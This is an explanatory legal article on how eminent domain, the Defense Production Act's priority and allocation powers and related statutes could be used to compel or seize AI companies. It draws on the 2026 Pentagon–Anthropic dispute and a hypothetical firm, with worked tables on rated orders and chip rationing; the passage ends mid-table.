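# Eminent Domain, the Defense Production Act and Other Powers to Compel or Seize AI Companies

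## What governments can compel, and what an AI company has to give

Eminent domain is the power of a government to take private property for public use if it pays just compensation, normally the property's fair market value. It is one of several powers that let a state make a private firm serve it first, ration the firm's output, or take over the firm. The most important of the others in the United States is the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 statute that lets the president direct private industry for the national defense. Legislators wrote these laws with land, steel and trucks in mind. Whether they apply to artificial intelligence companies became a practical question in February 2026, when the Pentagon threatened to invoke the DPA against Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026).

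A government can act on a company in several different ways, and an AI company has various things it might want, so what it can compel varies considerably from case to case.

### Six acts of government

A government that buys from a company is a customer like any other. If the army asks to charter two coaches from a bus company, the company can refuse or set conditions. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that the Pentagon began as this kind of customer of Anthropic and accepted contract terms that ruled out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

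When a government regulates property, it sets rules but leaves ownership unchanged. For example, it may limit drivers' working hours and require every bus to pass an inspection. An export control is also regulation, because it limits where a product may go without changing who owns it. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against an export control that covered its models.

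A priority order changes whom a company serves first. During a flood, for example, officials might order a bus company to carry evacuees before the tour groups it has already booked. The company still runs the buses and collects a fare. Requisition goes further by letting officials acquire the buses, or the use of them for a fortnight, under an emergency statute, even if the owner objects.

If a city takes a bus company's depot to widen a road, it is using eminent domain, or "condemning" the depot in legal terms. If the state becomes the company's owner, or takes lasting control of its routes, fares and managers, it has nationalized the company.

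These six acts can overlap. A state may nationalize a firm by buying it, passing a special law or condemning its shares, and a requisition may well be a taking in the constitutional sense, meaning an act that triggers the duty to pay. The six are still worth distinguishing, because an official who has the power to do one does not automatically have the power to do another.

The hardest line to draw is between regulating property and taking it. The Heritage Foundation's *The Takings Clause* gives the basic rule, that a government must pay for private property it takes, and adds that a regulation can sometimes count as a taking even when nobody has physically seized anything. A small intrusion can be enough. The Congressional Research Service's *The Takings Clause of the Constitution* (2023) describes a 1982 case about a law that made landlords accept cable television equipment on their buildings.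 Each box took up about one and a half cubic feet and cost the landlord almost nothing, but the Supreme Court found a taking because the law authorised a permanent physical occupation. An owner whose only complaint is that a rule lowered the property's value has a weaker claim and may get nothing.

### Authority and payment

Each of these acts, except an ordinary purchase, raises the question of whether the legislature has authorised it and whether the government must pay the owner.

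The US Constitution does not mention eminent domain by name. In *Kohl v. United States* (1875), the Supreme Court inferred the power partly from the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which reads "nor shall private property be taken for public use, without just compensation," because a requirement to pay for taken property implies a power to take it. Officials generally also need a statute, which may set strict conditions. For example, the secretary of transportation can condemn land for an interstate highway only if the state has requested it and agreed to pay part of the cost, and the secretary finds that the state cannot get the land itself in time. Porcaro (2026) points out in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* that if a president seized a company without such a statute, its shareholders could argue that the president first needed Congress's approval.

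The "public use" requirement limits the government less than it might seem to, because the Supreme Court defers heavily to legislatures on what the public needs. In 1954 the Court called the judiciary's role in deciding this "an extremely narrow one."

Eminent domain applies to personal property as well as land, and Porcaro counts copyrights, patents and corporate stock among the things a government can seize. When the government goes to court to condemn property, it in effect admits that it owes the owner money, and the dispute is mostly about how much. It can take possession as soon as it files a declaration of taking. But often the government files nothing and denies that it has taken anything, so the owner has to sue for what is called inverse condemnation. Such claims against the federal government usually go to the Court of Federal Claims, which, the Congressional Research Service explains,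 can award compensation but generally does not order the government to stop. Compensation is a tolerable remedy for the owner of a flooded field but a weaker one for the owner of a secret, because money can't make the information secret again.

Whether the government has the legal power to act is a separate question from whether it must pay compensation. Congress may have clearly authorised a regulation for which the government owes no compensation, and a president who offers the full market price for a factory may still have no lawful power to take it.

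### The parts of an AI company

Much of an AI company is intangible, whereas a bus company consists mostly of objects that a court officer could find and tag. Lawyers therefore have to fit the parts of an AI company into legal categories developed for other things.

| Part | What it is | Nearest legal category |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The learned numbers that make up a trained model | Intangible property, chiefly a trade secret |
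| Chips | Specialised processors for training and running models | Goods |
| Data centers | The sites, buildings and power connections | Land |
| Rented computing capacity | A right to use another firm's chips and buildings | Contract or lease |
| Hosted service | Running the model and returning answers to customers | A service, sold by contract |
| Usage limits | Terms that forbid certain uses of the model | Contract |
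| Trained behaviour | How the model responds, including what it refuses | A feature of the weights, which only further work can change |
| Staff | The people who build and run all this | Labour |
| Shares | Votes and claims on profit | Intangible property |

The weights matter most, because whoever has a copy and enough computers can run the model. Unlike physical property, they can be copied without taking the original, but they are valuable to the company largely because nobody else has them. It is unsettled whether copyright also protects numbers produced by a training process.

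Of the things a government might want from an AI company, computing capacity is the one the company is least likely to own. Anthropic, for example, published a prospectus in October 2026, before offering its shares to the public. It had spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of the year, and by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). The chips and buildings are on other companies' balance sheets. The main suppliers are Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are also Anthropic's investors, customers and competitors. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) also reports deals with Elon Musk's SpaceX for up to $120.5 billion of capacity through 2029. Even for its own planned data centers, Anthropic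 will rely on partners to find the land and power and manage the sites, and will pay them $125.2 billion in rent over five years.

Forlini puts Anthropic's total commitments at $542 billion to $567 billion, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts them at roughly $800 billion. Adding the SpaceX deals and the five-year rent to Forlini's figures gives about $790 billion to $810 billion, which may explain the whole difference. On either estimate, an official who wanted the chips Claude runs on would mostly have to send the order to someone other than Anthropic. Anthropic itself could give up its right to use them.

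Most customers never receive the weights. They send requests to a hosted service, which runs the model on those rented machines and returns the answers. In a funding announcement reposted by GIC, a Singaporean state investor, Anthropic described Claude as the first frontier model available on all three of the largest cloud platforms (Amazon, Google and Microsoft). The cloud firms therefore supply the machines that run the model and also sell access to it.

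People often use "guardrails" to mean both usage limits and trained behaviour, which have little in common legally. A usage limit is a contract term that the parties can quickly delete without changing the model. A trained refusal is part of the model's weights, and removing it requires more training, which takes skilled people and computing time. Rozenshtein bases his analysis of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic on this difference. He adds that if a company's choices in shaping its model are editorial, training may count as expression, and an order to reverse those choices would raise a free speech question that an order about contract terms may not. Courts have not settled this question.

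Staff are the hardest part of an AI company for a government to take. Eminent domain reaches property, and an engineer's future work is not the company's property, so even if a government acquired everything else on the list, the staff could still quit. In November 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang*, defense officials considered using emergency powers to restore Jensen Huang at the chip designer Nvidia, but the DPA gives a president no say over whom a private firm hires or dismisses, including its executives.

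Control of a company can be separate from ownership of its value. In the simplest company, every share carries one vote and an equal claim on the profits, so anyone with 51 percent of the stock has control and 51 percent of the value. Porcaro shows that many technology firms have split the two. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13 percent of Meta and controls 61 percent of the votes. A nonprofit holds 26 percent of OpenAI's stock and can appoint the whole board. Anthropic has gone furthest, with two special shares that carry no claim on the company's economic value. The Long-Term Benefit Trust controls one, which lets it appoint a majority of the board. The founders' company owns the other, which has 50.1 percent of the voting power. Mowshowitz takes the filing to mean that the founders will largely run Anthropic until enough of them have left, and the trust will after that. Anyone who wanted to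 direct Anthropic would therefore need those two shares far more than the millions of ordinary ones.

### Five demands on one company

Larkfield is a hypothetical company with 900 employees and one large model. It owns its offices, rents nearly all its chips from two cloud firms, and sells access to the model through a hosted service. Its standard contract forbids customers to use the model for mass surveillance or for weapons that choose their own targets, and its engineers have separately trained the model to refuse such work. Three founders hold a special class of shares with most of the votes. The defense department is already a customer on the standard terms, but it now wants more and might make any of five demands.

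1. Priority service. At busy hours Larkfield's customers have to wait. The department wants Larkfield to answer its requests before anyone else's, with the same model at the same price.
2. Removal of usage limits. The department wants the same model under a contract without the two prohibitions. Nobody alters the weights, so the model may go on refusing some of what the contract now permits.
3. A retrained model. The department wants Larkfield's engineers to train the refusals out. That would take their time and a good deal of computing capacity, and it would produce a set of weights that did not exist before.
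4. A copy of the weights. The department wants the files on its own servers. Larkfield keeps its copy and can go on selling the service, but it no longer decides who runs the model or for what purpose, and there is now a second place from which a thief could steal it.
5. Control of the company. The department wants to decide what Larkfield builds and who leads it. It might go after all the shares, a bare majority of them or just the founders' special class. It might also leave every share where it is and put an official in charge.

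The first three demands differ in how far each departs from what Larkfield already sells. According to Rozenshtein, a central question under the DPA is whether the government is asking for an existing product or a new one. Priority service is plainly the existing product delivered sooner, while a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The second demand is the contested one, because the department would say it wants the same model on different terms, and Larkfield would reply that the terms are part of what it sells.

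Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls outright for the fifth demand, nationalization, comparing AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold. Investors have had some notice too, since Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, lists possible nationalization among the political risks around Anthropic's share offering. Porcaro, however, thinks the prospectus may have left out the danger that the government seizes control at a steep discount.

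The fourth demand could make several of the others unnecessary, though it may look more modest than the fifth. With the weights on its own servers, the department would not need a place in Larkfield's queue, and Larkfield's contract terms would no longer restrict its use of the model. It could also attempt the retraining itself, but it would still need chips and people who knew how to do the work.

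## Priority orders under the Defense Production Act

Priority service is the first of the five demands on Larkfield, and the one the Defense Production Act (DPA) fits best. Congress passed the DPA in September 1950 so the Truman administration could get what it needed from industry for the Korean War. Three of the statute's original seven titles remain, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

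| Title | What it covered in 1950 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| I | Priorities and allocations | In force |
| II | Requisition and condemnation of property | Lapsed in 1953 |
| III | Loans, purchases and other money to expand production | In force |
| IV | Price and wage controls | Lapsed in 1953 |
| V | Settlement of labour disputes | Lapsed in 1953 |
| VI | Controls on consumer and real estate credit | Lapsed in 1953 |
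| VII | General provisions, including definitions and information demands | In force |

Of the four lapsed titles, Title II would matter most to an AI company. It let the president requisition equipment and supplies, and the materials and facilities needed to make them. He first had to determine that the need was immediate, that no other source could meet it, and that he had tried every other way of getting the property on fair terms. The owner was entitled to just compensation. Congress let Title II lapse in 1953, so a president who wanted to seize Larkfield's servers today would need authority under another statute.

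### The words of section 101(a)

Section 101(a) of the DPA (50 U.S.C. 4511) authorizes the president to issue priority orders. He may require that contracts or orders, other than employment contracts, which he "deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" take priority over all others. He may also require "any person he finds to be capable of their performance" to accept them. The same subsection gives him a separate power, with its own conditions, to allocate materials, services and facilities among users.

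Section 101(a) lets the government require a company to accept its order and fill it ahead of other customers' orders. The duty to accept matters as much as the priority, because if the president could only rearrange existing contracts, a company could escape by refusing to sign one.

The word "deems" leaves the judgment to the president, so a court would probably give him wide latitude on whether an order promotes the national defense. The DPA also defines national defense broadly. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) quotes the full definition, which includes military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space "and any directly related activity." Congress added emergency preparedness to the definition in 1994 and the protection of critical infrastructure in 2003.

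Section 101(a) covers services as well as goods. The DPA defines services to include work needed for the production or use of an industrial resource or a critical technology item, and work for other national defense programs. Running a hosted model to answer the Defense Department's requests fits that definition fairly easily.

Because section 101(a) excludes employment contracts, the government can use it to order a shipyard to build a destroyer first, but not to make a welder work there or to keep an executive such as Nvidia's Jensen Huang in his job. The DPA provides for a reserve of industry executives whom the government can call into service, but its members are volunteers.

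### How a rated order works

Presidents rarely sign priority orders themselves. Executive Order 13603, which President Obama issued in 2012, divides the Title I powers among six departments by resource. Agriculture handles food, Energy handles energy, Health and Human Services handles health resources, Transportation handles civil transport, and Defense handles water. Commerce handles everything else, which would include chips, servers and AI services.

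The Commerce Department exercises its share of this authority through the Defense Priorities and Allocations System regulations (15 C.F.R. Part 700). They let the Pentagon and several other agencies place rated orders for programs the government has already approved. A contracting officer could therefore send Larkfield a rated order without a White House announcement.

The order needs four things:

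- a priority rating
- a required delivery date
- the signature of someone with authority to place it
- a statement that this is a rated order and that the supplier must follow the regulations

"As soon as possible" does not count as a delivery date. The government can sign a general contract with no delivery date and order deliveries later, but each of those orders needs its own date and counts as a rated order only from the day the supplier receives it.

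The rating is either DO or DX, followed by a symbol for the program, such as A7 for electronic and communications equipment. DO orders take priority over unrated orders, and DX orders take priority over both. The Pentagon's leadership reserves the DX rating for the few programs it considers most urgent.

Larkfield would have 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order, and would have to give written reasons for a rejection. In an emergency, the government can demand an answer within six hours if the order responds to a disaster that has already happened, or within twelve if it prepares for an imminent one.

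The supplier must reject a delivery date it cannot meet. It must also reject a DO order that would interfere with rated orders it has already accepted, or a DX order that would interfere with DX orders it has already accepted. In each case, it must offer the earliest date it can meet. A conflict with unrated orders is not a sufficient reason to reject a rated order.

In other cases the supplier may choose to reject the order:

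- The buyer will not meet the supplier's regularly established terms of sale or payment.
- The supplier does not sell the item or perform the service.
- The supplier makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the past two years.
- The buyer is a private firm that makes the item or performs the service itself.
- Filling the order would violate another Commerce Department order or regulation under the DPA.

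None of these would help Larkfield against the first demand, because the department wants a service Larkfield already sells, at the usual price and on the usual terms. The first two matter when the government wants a contract without usage limits or a model that does not yet exist.

Once Larkfield accepts the order, it must schedule its work to deliver on time. It has to displace other customers only if it could not otherwise meet the date. It can't charge the government more than it charges for comparable unrated orders, or impose different terms.

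The rating also passes down the supply chain. If Larkfield needs more chips to fill the order, it must place a rated order with its cloud provider, which must do the same with its own suppliers. Each firm can use the rating only for what it needs to fill the government's order, so Larkfield could not use it to get cheap or early capacity for its other customers.

Willfully disobeying a priority order is a crime punishable by up to a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both. The government can also ask a court to order compliance, which is probably the more serious threat to a large company.

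When a priority order pushes back a supplier's other customers, section 707 of the DPA protects the supplier from liability for damages or penalties that result "directly or indirectly" from complying with the order, even if a court later finds it invalid. In the best-known case, Eastern Air Lines sued the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas over late deliveries of passenger jets during the Vietnam War. A jury awarded the airline about $24.5 million, but a federal appeals court overturned the verdict in 1976 because the law excused delays caused by putting military production first.

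In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court held that section 707 gives a contractor a defense against lawsuits but does not require the government to reimburse it for what it pays out. The section also does not stop a dissatisfied customer from leaving.

### Who waits when the department goes first

Suppose Larkfield's rented chips can answer 100,000 requests per minute. At the busiest time of day, its ordinary customers send 110,000, so 10,000 are late. The department then places a DO order for 15,000 requests per minute during working hours, starting two months later.

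Larkfield has to serve those 15,000 first, which leaves room for 85,000 of the other 110,000. Late requests rise from 10,000 to 25,000.

| Situation | Capacity | Rated requests | Ordinary requests | Ordinary requests that are late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy hour, no rated order | 100,000 | 0 | 110,000 | 10,000 (9%) |
| Busy hour, DO order | 100,000 | 15,000 | 110,000 | 25,000 (23%) |
| Busy hour, DO order and a DX order for 10,000 | 100,000 | 25,000 | 110,000 | 35,000 (32%) |
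| Busy hour, DO order and 10,000 of extra rented capacity | 110,000 | 15,000 | 110,000 | 15,000 (14%) |
| Quiet hour, DO order | 100,000 | 15,000 | 60,000 | 0 |

The DX order in the third row does not interfere with the department's DO order, because Larkfield has enough capacity for both. The difference between the two ratings would matter only if rated requests alone exceeded 100,000 per minute.

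In the fourth row, Larkfield has passed the rating on to its cloud provider and obtained more chips. Its customers are better off than in the second row, but if the provider had no idle machines, some of the provider's other tenants now have fewer machines. Because most AI companies rent their chips, a rated order for AI service could easily delay businesses that have nothing to do with AI.

Larkfield could also pause training its next model and give the department the chips used for that work, an option the table leaves out. No customer would wait longer than before, but the next model would arrive later.

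At one cent per request, the department would pay $9,000 an hour, or $1.44 million a month for eight hours a day and twenty working days. This is the ordinary price and includes nothing for the inconvenience to anyone else. The maximum fine for defying the order equals a little over an hour of this revenue.

The first demand is therefore well within the DPA, as long as the department asks for a definite quantity of an existing service by a definite date. A vaguer instruction, such as to "put the military first" in everything Larkfield does, would not be a proper rated order. An order for all 100,000 requests per minute would meet the formal requirements, but it would shut out every civilian user and start to look like rationing, which comes under the allocation power.

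### How often the government uses the power

Rated orders are routine in military procurement. The Defense Department has said it places about 300,000 a year, nearly all with the lower DO rating. Most go to firms that sell to the military anyway and cause no dispute. The power therefore looks less drastic than its reputation suggests, but most of the experience with it comes from willing suppliers.

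The cases that made the news were outside ordinary defense work. In March 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, President Trump directed his health secretary to use the DPA to get ventilators from General Motors (GM). GM had never sold ventilators, but it was already preparing to build them with Ventec, a small company that sold them. In April, the health department placed a rated contract with GM for 30,000 ventilators at a price of $489.4 million. GM did make a new kind of product under the DPA, but because it had started voluntarily, the case provides little evidence about whether the government could force an unwilling firm to do so.

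The government can also use the DPA to help a company get supplies, as it did during the 2022 baby formula shortage. President Biden invoked the act in May, after the closure of a large Abbott plant had left shops short of formula. The health department let Abbott and another manufacturer, Reckitt, put priority ratings on orders for ingredients and supplies, including sugar and corn syrup. This compelled the suppliers and benefited the formula makers. An administration could similarly let an AI company put priority ratings on orders for chips or electrical equipment, if the administration could connect the company's work to national defense.

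The Congressional Research Service reports that the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which had a leading role in using the DPA during the pandemic, acknowledged that it may not have had enough trained staff. This could have contributed to confusion among other agencies.

### Money, information and voluntary agreements

News reports often say that a president has "invoked the Defense Production Act" without saying which part. The omission usually matters because only Title I lets the government require companies to accept and fill its orders.

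Title III lets the president use loans, loan guarantees, purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies to expand the supply of what the country needs for its defense. A company can decline all of these. In April 2026, President Trump invoked Title III to increase natural gas and other energy capacity. The Congressional Research Service counts at least $13.1 billion in appropriations for the DPA since fiscal 2020, and the Defense Department asked for about $30.4 billion for fiscal 2027.

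Some Title III money has recently gone into company shares. In July 2025 the rare earths miner MP Materials announced that the Defense Department would buy $400 million of its preferred stock, which put the department on course to become its largest shareholder. The department relied on Section 303, which mentions purchases and subsidies but does not expressly authorise investments in shares. The government might therefore be able to use Title III to become a part-owner of an AI company, but only with the company's agreement.

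Colin Grabow of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues in *The Defense Production Act* (2026) that a law for wartime mobilisation has become a general tool for presidents of both parties to subsidise industries they favour. He objects mainly to the spending, so his criticism would apply even if no president ever sent a company a rated order it didn't want.

Section 705, in Title VII of the DPA, lets the president demand any information he judges he needs to enforce or administer the act, through reports, inspections and sworn testimony. The usual purpose is to find out what industry can produce.

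President Biden applied this power to AI in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. Companies that were developing the most powerful models had to tell the Commerce Department about:

- their training plans and how they protected the training process
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they secured them
- the results of safety tests, including attempts to make the model misbehave

Until Commerce set its own threshold, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies with very large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

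In September 2024 Commerce proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but it had not finalized the rule when President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025. Critics had argued that section 705 exists to support the other DPA powers and could not authorize a standing system of AI oversight. No court decided the point before the order ended. The companies had to describe their models and safeguards but did not have to hand over the weights. A demand for the weights would be much harder to justify as a request for information.

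Section 708, also in Title VII, allows voluntary agreements between competitors, who normally risk an antitrust suit if they coordinate production. If the government approves and supervises the agreement, firms can use it as a defense when they are sued over actions they took to carry it out. The president must first find that conditions exist which "may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs." He may then consult industry about an agreement, which firms are free not to join.

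The wording of a presidential finding shows which power the president is invoking. If President Trump's finding of June 11, 2026 uses the "direct threat" wording, it allows voluntary agreements but compels nobody. Before the government can control a civilian market under Title I, the president must instead find that a material is "scarce and critical" and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption to civilian supply.

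### An act that keeps expiring

Most of the DPA expires unless Congress renews it, and Congress has renewed its provisions at least 53 times since 1950. The Congressional Research Service identifies two lapses in the past 40 years. The first ran from October 1990 to August 1991 and covered the whole Gulf War, so the government used other procurement laws instead to give military orders priority.

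The second lapse began in October 2025, when a six-year extension ran out during a government shutdown. Congress ended the lapse on November 12 with *Public Law 119-37* (2025), which revived the DPA until January 30, 2026. The annual defense authorization act then extended it to September 30, 2026.

The next extension was shorter still. A Senate Appropriations Committee draft, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moved the expiration date from September 30 to December 11, 2026. The draft became part of a stopgap funding bill, and the version sent to the House has a division with the same title, according to the Congressional Record's *Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027*. The bill passed the Senate 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, and became law on September 2, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

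As of December 9, 2026, the DPA was in force with two days left. That day the House voted 344 to 74 for another stopgap, which would fund most of the government until March 19, 2027. The Senate was working on a larger package of its own, as Freking (2026) reports in *The House passes a short-term government funding bill*. The new funding date in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026) would not by itself extend the DPA, because Congress has to change the expiry date in section 717(a) of the DPA.

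Four provisions of the DPA never expire: the section 707 protection from lawsuits, the section 708 rules on voluntary agreements, the review of foreign investments, and the restriction on using the DPA for wage and price controls. If the rest of the Act lapsed, Larkfield would still be protected for having obeyed earlier orders, but the government could not use section 101(a) to issue a new one.

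### The DPA Modernization Act

The *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would renew the DPA for five years, until September 30, 2031, and change several of the rules. Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, introduced it in February with two Republican and two Democratic cosponsors. The Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April. By mid-August nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate.

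The bill's smallest edit, striking "or appropriate" from section 101(a), may be its most important for priority orders. The president would have to deem an order "necessary" to promote the national defense. At present, the department could justify moving ahead of Larkfield's other customers by saying that it would be useful. Under the bill, it would have to say that this was necessary, which would be harder to argue if a rival company had a comparable model and spare capacity. But the president would still decide, so a court might not examine the claim very closely.

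The bill would also raise the maximum fine for disobeying a Title I order from $10,000 to $100,000. In the Larkfield example, $100,000 is about eleven hours of revenue from the department's order, so the possibility of prison or a court order would remain the main deterrent.

The bill also lists three situations: a national emergency declared by the president, a natural disaster declared under the Stafford Act (the main federal disaster relief law), and a public health emergency. The list is in section 101(b), which restricts only the use of Title I "to control the general distribution of any material in the civilian market." Going by the text, an ordinary rated order to Larkfield would not need a declared emergency. The Congressional Research Service reads the list more broadly, as allowing the president to use Title I only in one of the three situations. If that were right, the bill would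 end most of the routine military orders that the Pentagon places in peacetime, which a committee seems unlikely to approve unanimously.

The bill would limit any government control of a civilian market to one year. The president could extend that control by up to 180 days by reporting to Congress that the extension was essential to meet defense needs.

For investments under Title III, the bill would bar the government from buying shares that would leave it with 15 percent or more of a company. The government could invest only if the company could not raise more equity from private sources on commercially reasonable terms, and it would have to sell its shares as soon as commercially feasible. A leading AI company that can easily find investors would not qualify. The cap limits shares but not votes, so if the special class that gives Larkfield's founders their majority of votes made up less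 than 15 percent of all the shares, the cap alone would not stop the government from buying control from founders willing to sell.

One smaller provision would create a subcommittee on emerging technology, including AI, within the committee that coordinates use of the DPA. Another would require agencies that buy software with DPA money to choose products already on the commercial market, unless none was available that met their needs, cost less or was practical to buy. This would push agencies towards the model Larkfield already sells and away from a specially trained one, but it would apply to spending and would not limit what the government can demand through a rated order.

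In June, Davidson also tried to add the whole bill to the annual defense authorization bill through the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). Congress has often renewed the DPA through defense authorization acts, including those for fiscal 2019 and fiscal 2026. On December 8, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the fiscal 2027 text that House and Senate negotiators had agreed on. Congress had not passed that bill by December 9, so the existing section 101(a), with "or appropriate" and the $10,000 fine, was still law.

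## Allocation: rationing chips, computing capacity and access to models

A rated order requires a supplier to serve one customer first, and everyone else gets whatever is left. An allocation order divides up the supply among different uses. The government could use one to tell cloud providers how many of their chips may go to weapons research, how many to hospitals and how many to training new models, regardless of who had rented them.

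Section 101(a)(2) of the DPA, codified in the U.S. Code under *Priority in contracts and orders*, lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions, and to such extent" as he considers necessary or appropriate for the national defense. Congress added "services" in 1991, so the clause covers hosted models as well as chips and data centers.

### Set-asides, directives and allotments

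The Commerce Department would issue most allocation orders that affect AI. Its rules, set out in *Allocation Actions* in the Code of Federal Regulations, provide for three kinds of order.

| Order | What it does | What it could mean for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Set-aside | Makes a firm reserve capacity for rated orders that have not arrived yet | A cloud provider keeps 10,000 chips free for the military |
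| Directive | Makes a firm do something or stop doing it | A data center switches half its machines from one customer's work to another's |
| Allotment | Sets the most that may go to a particular defense use | A weapons laboratory may use up to 5,000 chips for a simulation |

A company can reject some rated orders, but it must accept every allocation order. If Larkfield could not comply with an allocation order in full, it would have to tell Commerce immediately and meanwhile do as much as it could. As with a rated order, it could not raise its price or change its usual terms.

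Allocation orders are also harder for the government to issue than rated orders. A Pentagon contracting officer can sign a rated order, but only a Commerce official can sign an allocation order. Commerce must first write a plan that states which defense programs it wants to support, how much capacity will go to each purpose, and how the allocation will affect civilian customers. The order itself must give start and end dates.

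Allocation is also meant as a last resort. Commerce may use it only if priority orders would not get defense programs enough of what they need, or would cause "severe and prolonged disruption" to the supply left for ordinary business. The department must spread the burden fairly among suppliers and may not ration at the retail level.

The rule against retail rationing would probably stop the government from capping how many questions each subscriber can ask a chatbot. It might still allow the government to divide a model's capacity among banks, power companies and federal agencies. The government could have a reason to do that if a new model were very good at finding security flaws and Larkfield could serve only a few customers at first.

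Officials already make such decisions. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, objected in 2026 that President Trump, without explicit authority from Congress, had taken control of when companies release new frontier models and who gets early access. An allocation order might supply some of that authority, but the Commerce Department would then have to put its reasons in a plan and set an end date.

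### Extra findings for the civilian market

Section 101(b) imposes an additional requirement when the government wants to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. Congress added the subsection in 1952. In 1953, as the Korean War was ending, Congress withdrew most of the power over civilian markets but left an exception for serious shortages.

To use the exception, the president must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense. He must also find that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without disrupting normal distribution so much that it causes "appreciable hardship." Under Commerce's rules, the secretary makes both findings in writing and sends them to the president for approval through two White House security advisers.

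The second finding explains why a government would ration chips to civilians. If the military bought all the chips it wanted during a shortage, some civilian customers might get none. Rationing could spread the shortage among them. The government could probably show that advanced AI chips are critical to defense, but it would have more trouble showing that ordinary purchases and rated orders would cause hardship that rationing would avoid.

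A national quota for AI chips would clearly count as controlling general distribution, but an order diverting some of one company's chips probably would not.

It is less clear whether the findings apply to AI services. Section 101(a)(2) covers materials, services and facilities, but section 101(b) restricts the control only of "any material." Read literally, section 101(b) would let a president ration access to models across the economy without making either finding. Commerce has not read it that way. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations* (2014) inserts "[or service]" after "material" each time it describes the findings, but only in the explanation published with the rule. The rule itself still says only "material."

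The DPA's definition of materials also includes services "ancillary to the use" of goods. Renting out chips might fit that definition, so an AI company could reasonably argue that the government must make the findings before it rations computing capacity.

### From steel to surgical masks

The government used allocation most heavily during the Korean War. Rozenshtein cites the rationing of aluminum, copper and other materials between military and civilian production. The main system was the Controlled Materials Plan, which a Commerce Department agency, the National Production Authority, started in July 1951 and modeled on a Second World War scheme.

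The plan controlled steel, copper and aluminum. Each quarter, government agencies reported how much of each metal their programs needed. Officials compared the total with what the mills could produce and cut the requests to fit. Each agency then divided its allotment among its main contractors, who passed shares to their subcontractors. The government did not need to ration every tank part and refrigerator separately, because nobody could make either without metal.

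Advanced chips play a similar role in AI, and few companies make them. But a chip keeps working for years, while a car factory uses up its steel and needs more the next quarter. Rationing only new chips would slow the growth of AI companies and leave existing computing capacity where it was. To redistribute that capacity, officials would have to ration time on machines already running.

The Controlled Materials Plan ended in 1953, and the allocation power then fell into disuse. In 2006 the Code of Federal Regulations listed only one set-aside, for metalworking machines. In 2014 the Bureau of Industry and Security reported that its records showed no allocation action "in decades," and that it expected to take one only in extraordinary circumstances.

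The government revived the allocation power during the COVID-19 pandemic. On March 18, 2020, President Trump found that protective equipment, ventilators and other medical resources met the section 101(b) criteria and let the health secretary control their distribution in the civilian market. In April, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) issued a rule, which it described as an allocation, barring exports of certain respirators, surgical masks and gloves without its approval.

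Legal writers disagree about how much the government has used the allocation power. Rozenshtein writes that the Trump and Biden administrations both used the DPA's broader powers to redirect medical supplies, vaccines and test kits to domestic production. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024), a memo by Charlie Bullock and colleagues, states that nobody has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War and that the Biden administration never invoked it. The FEMA rule shows that the claim about the period since the Cold War is too strong. Part of the disagreement may be over labels, since a rated order also redirects supplies when it makes a factory serve the government first. The FEMA rule mostly kept goods in the country, so it is weak evidence about whether the government could divide a scarce resource among American companies.

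Rozenshtein relies most here on James Baker, a former chief judge of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces. In *A DPA for the 21st Century* (2021), Baker generally thinks that existing laws give officials more control over AI than people assume, but he notes that the government has barely used allocation since the Korean War. He describes the allocation power's broad wording as the sort that "executive branch lawyers sneak into legislation when no one is watching." Because the power has been used so little, almost no court decisions narrow that wording, and none approves anything like rationing computing capacity.

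### A fifth of Larkfield's chips

Suppose Larkfield rents 50,000 chips. It uses 20,000 to serve customers, enough for 100,000 requests per minute, and 30,000 to train its next model over nine months. Just as the training starts, Commerce orders Larkfield to give up a fifth of its chips, or 10,000, for six months. A navy contractor will use them to run submarine simulations and has no interest in Larkfield's model.

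If the order doesn't specify which chips, Larkfield has to choose whether to take them from serving customers or from training its next model. Customers send 110,000 requests per minute at the busiest time of day.

| Source of the 10,000 chips | Chips left for training | Chips left for customers | Delay to the next model | Late requests per minute at the busiest time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No allocation | 30,000 | 20,000 | None | 10,000 (9%) |
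| All from training | 20,000 | 20,000 | 2 months | 10,000 (9%) |
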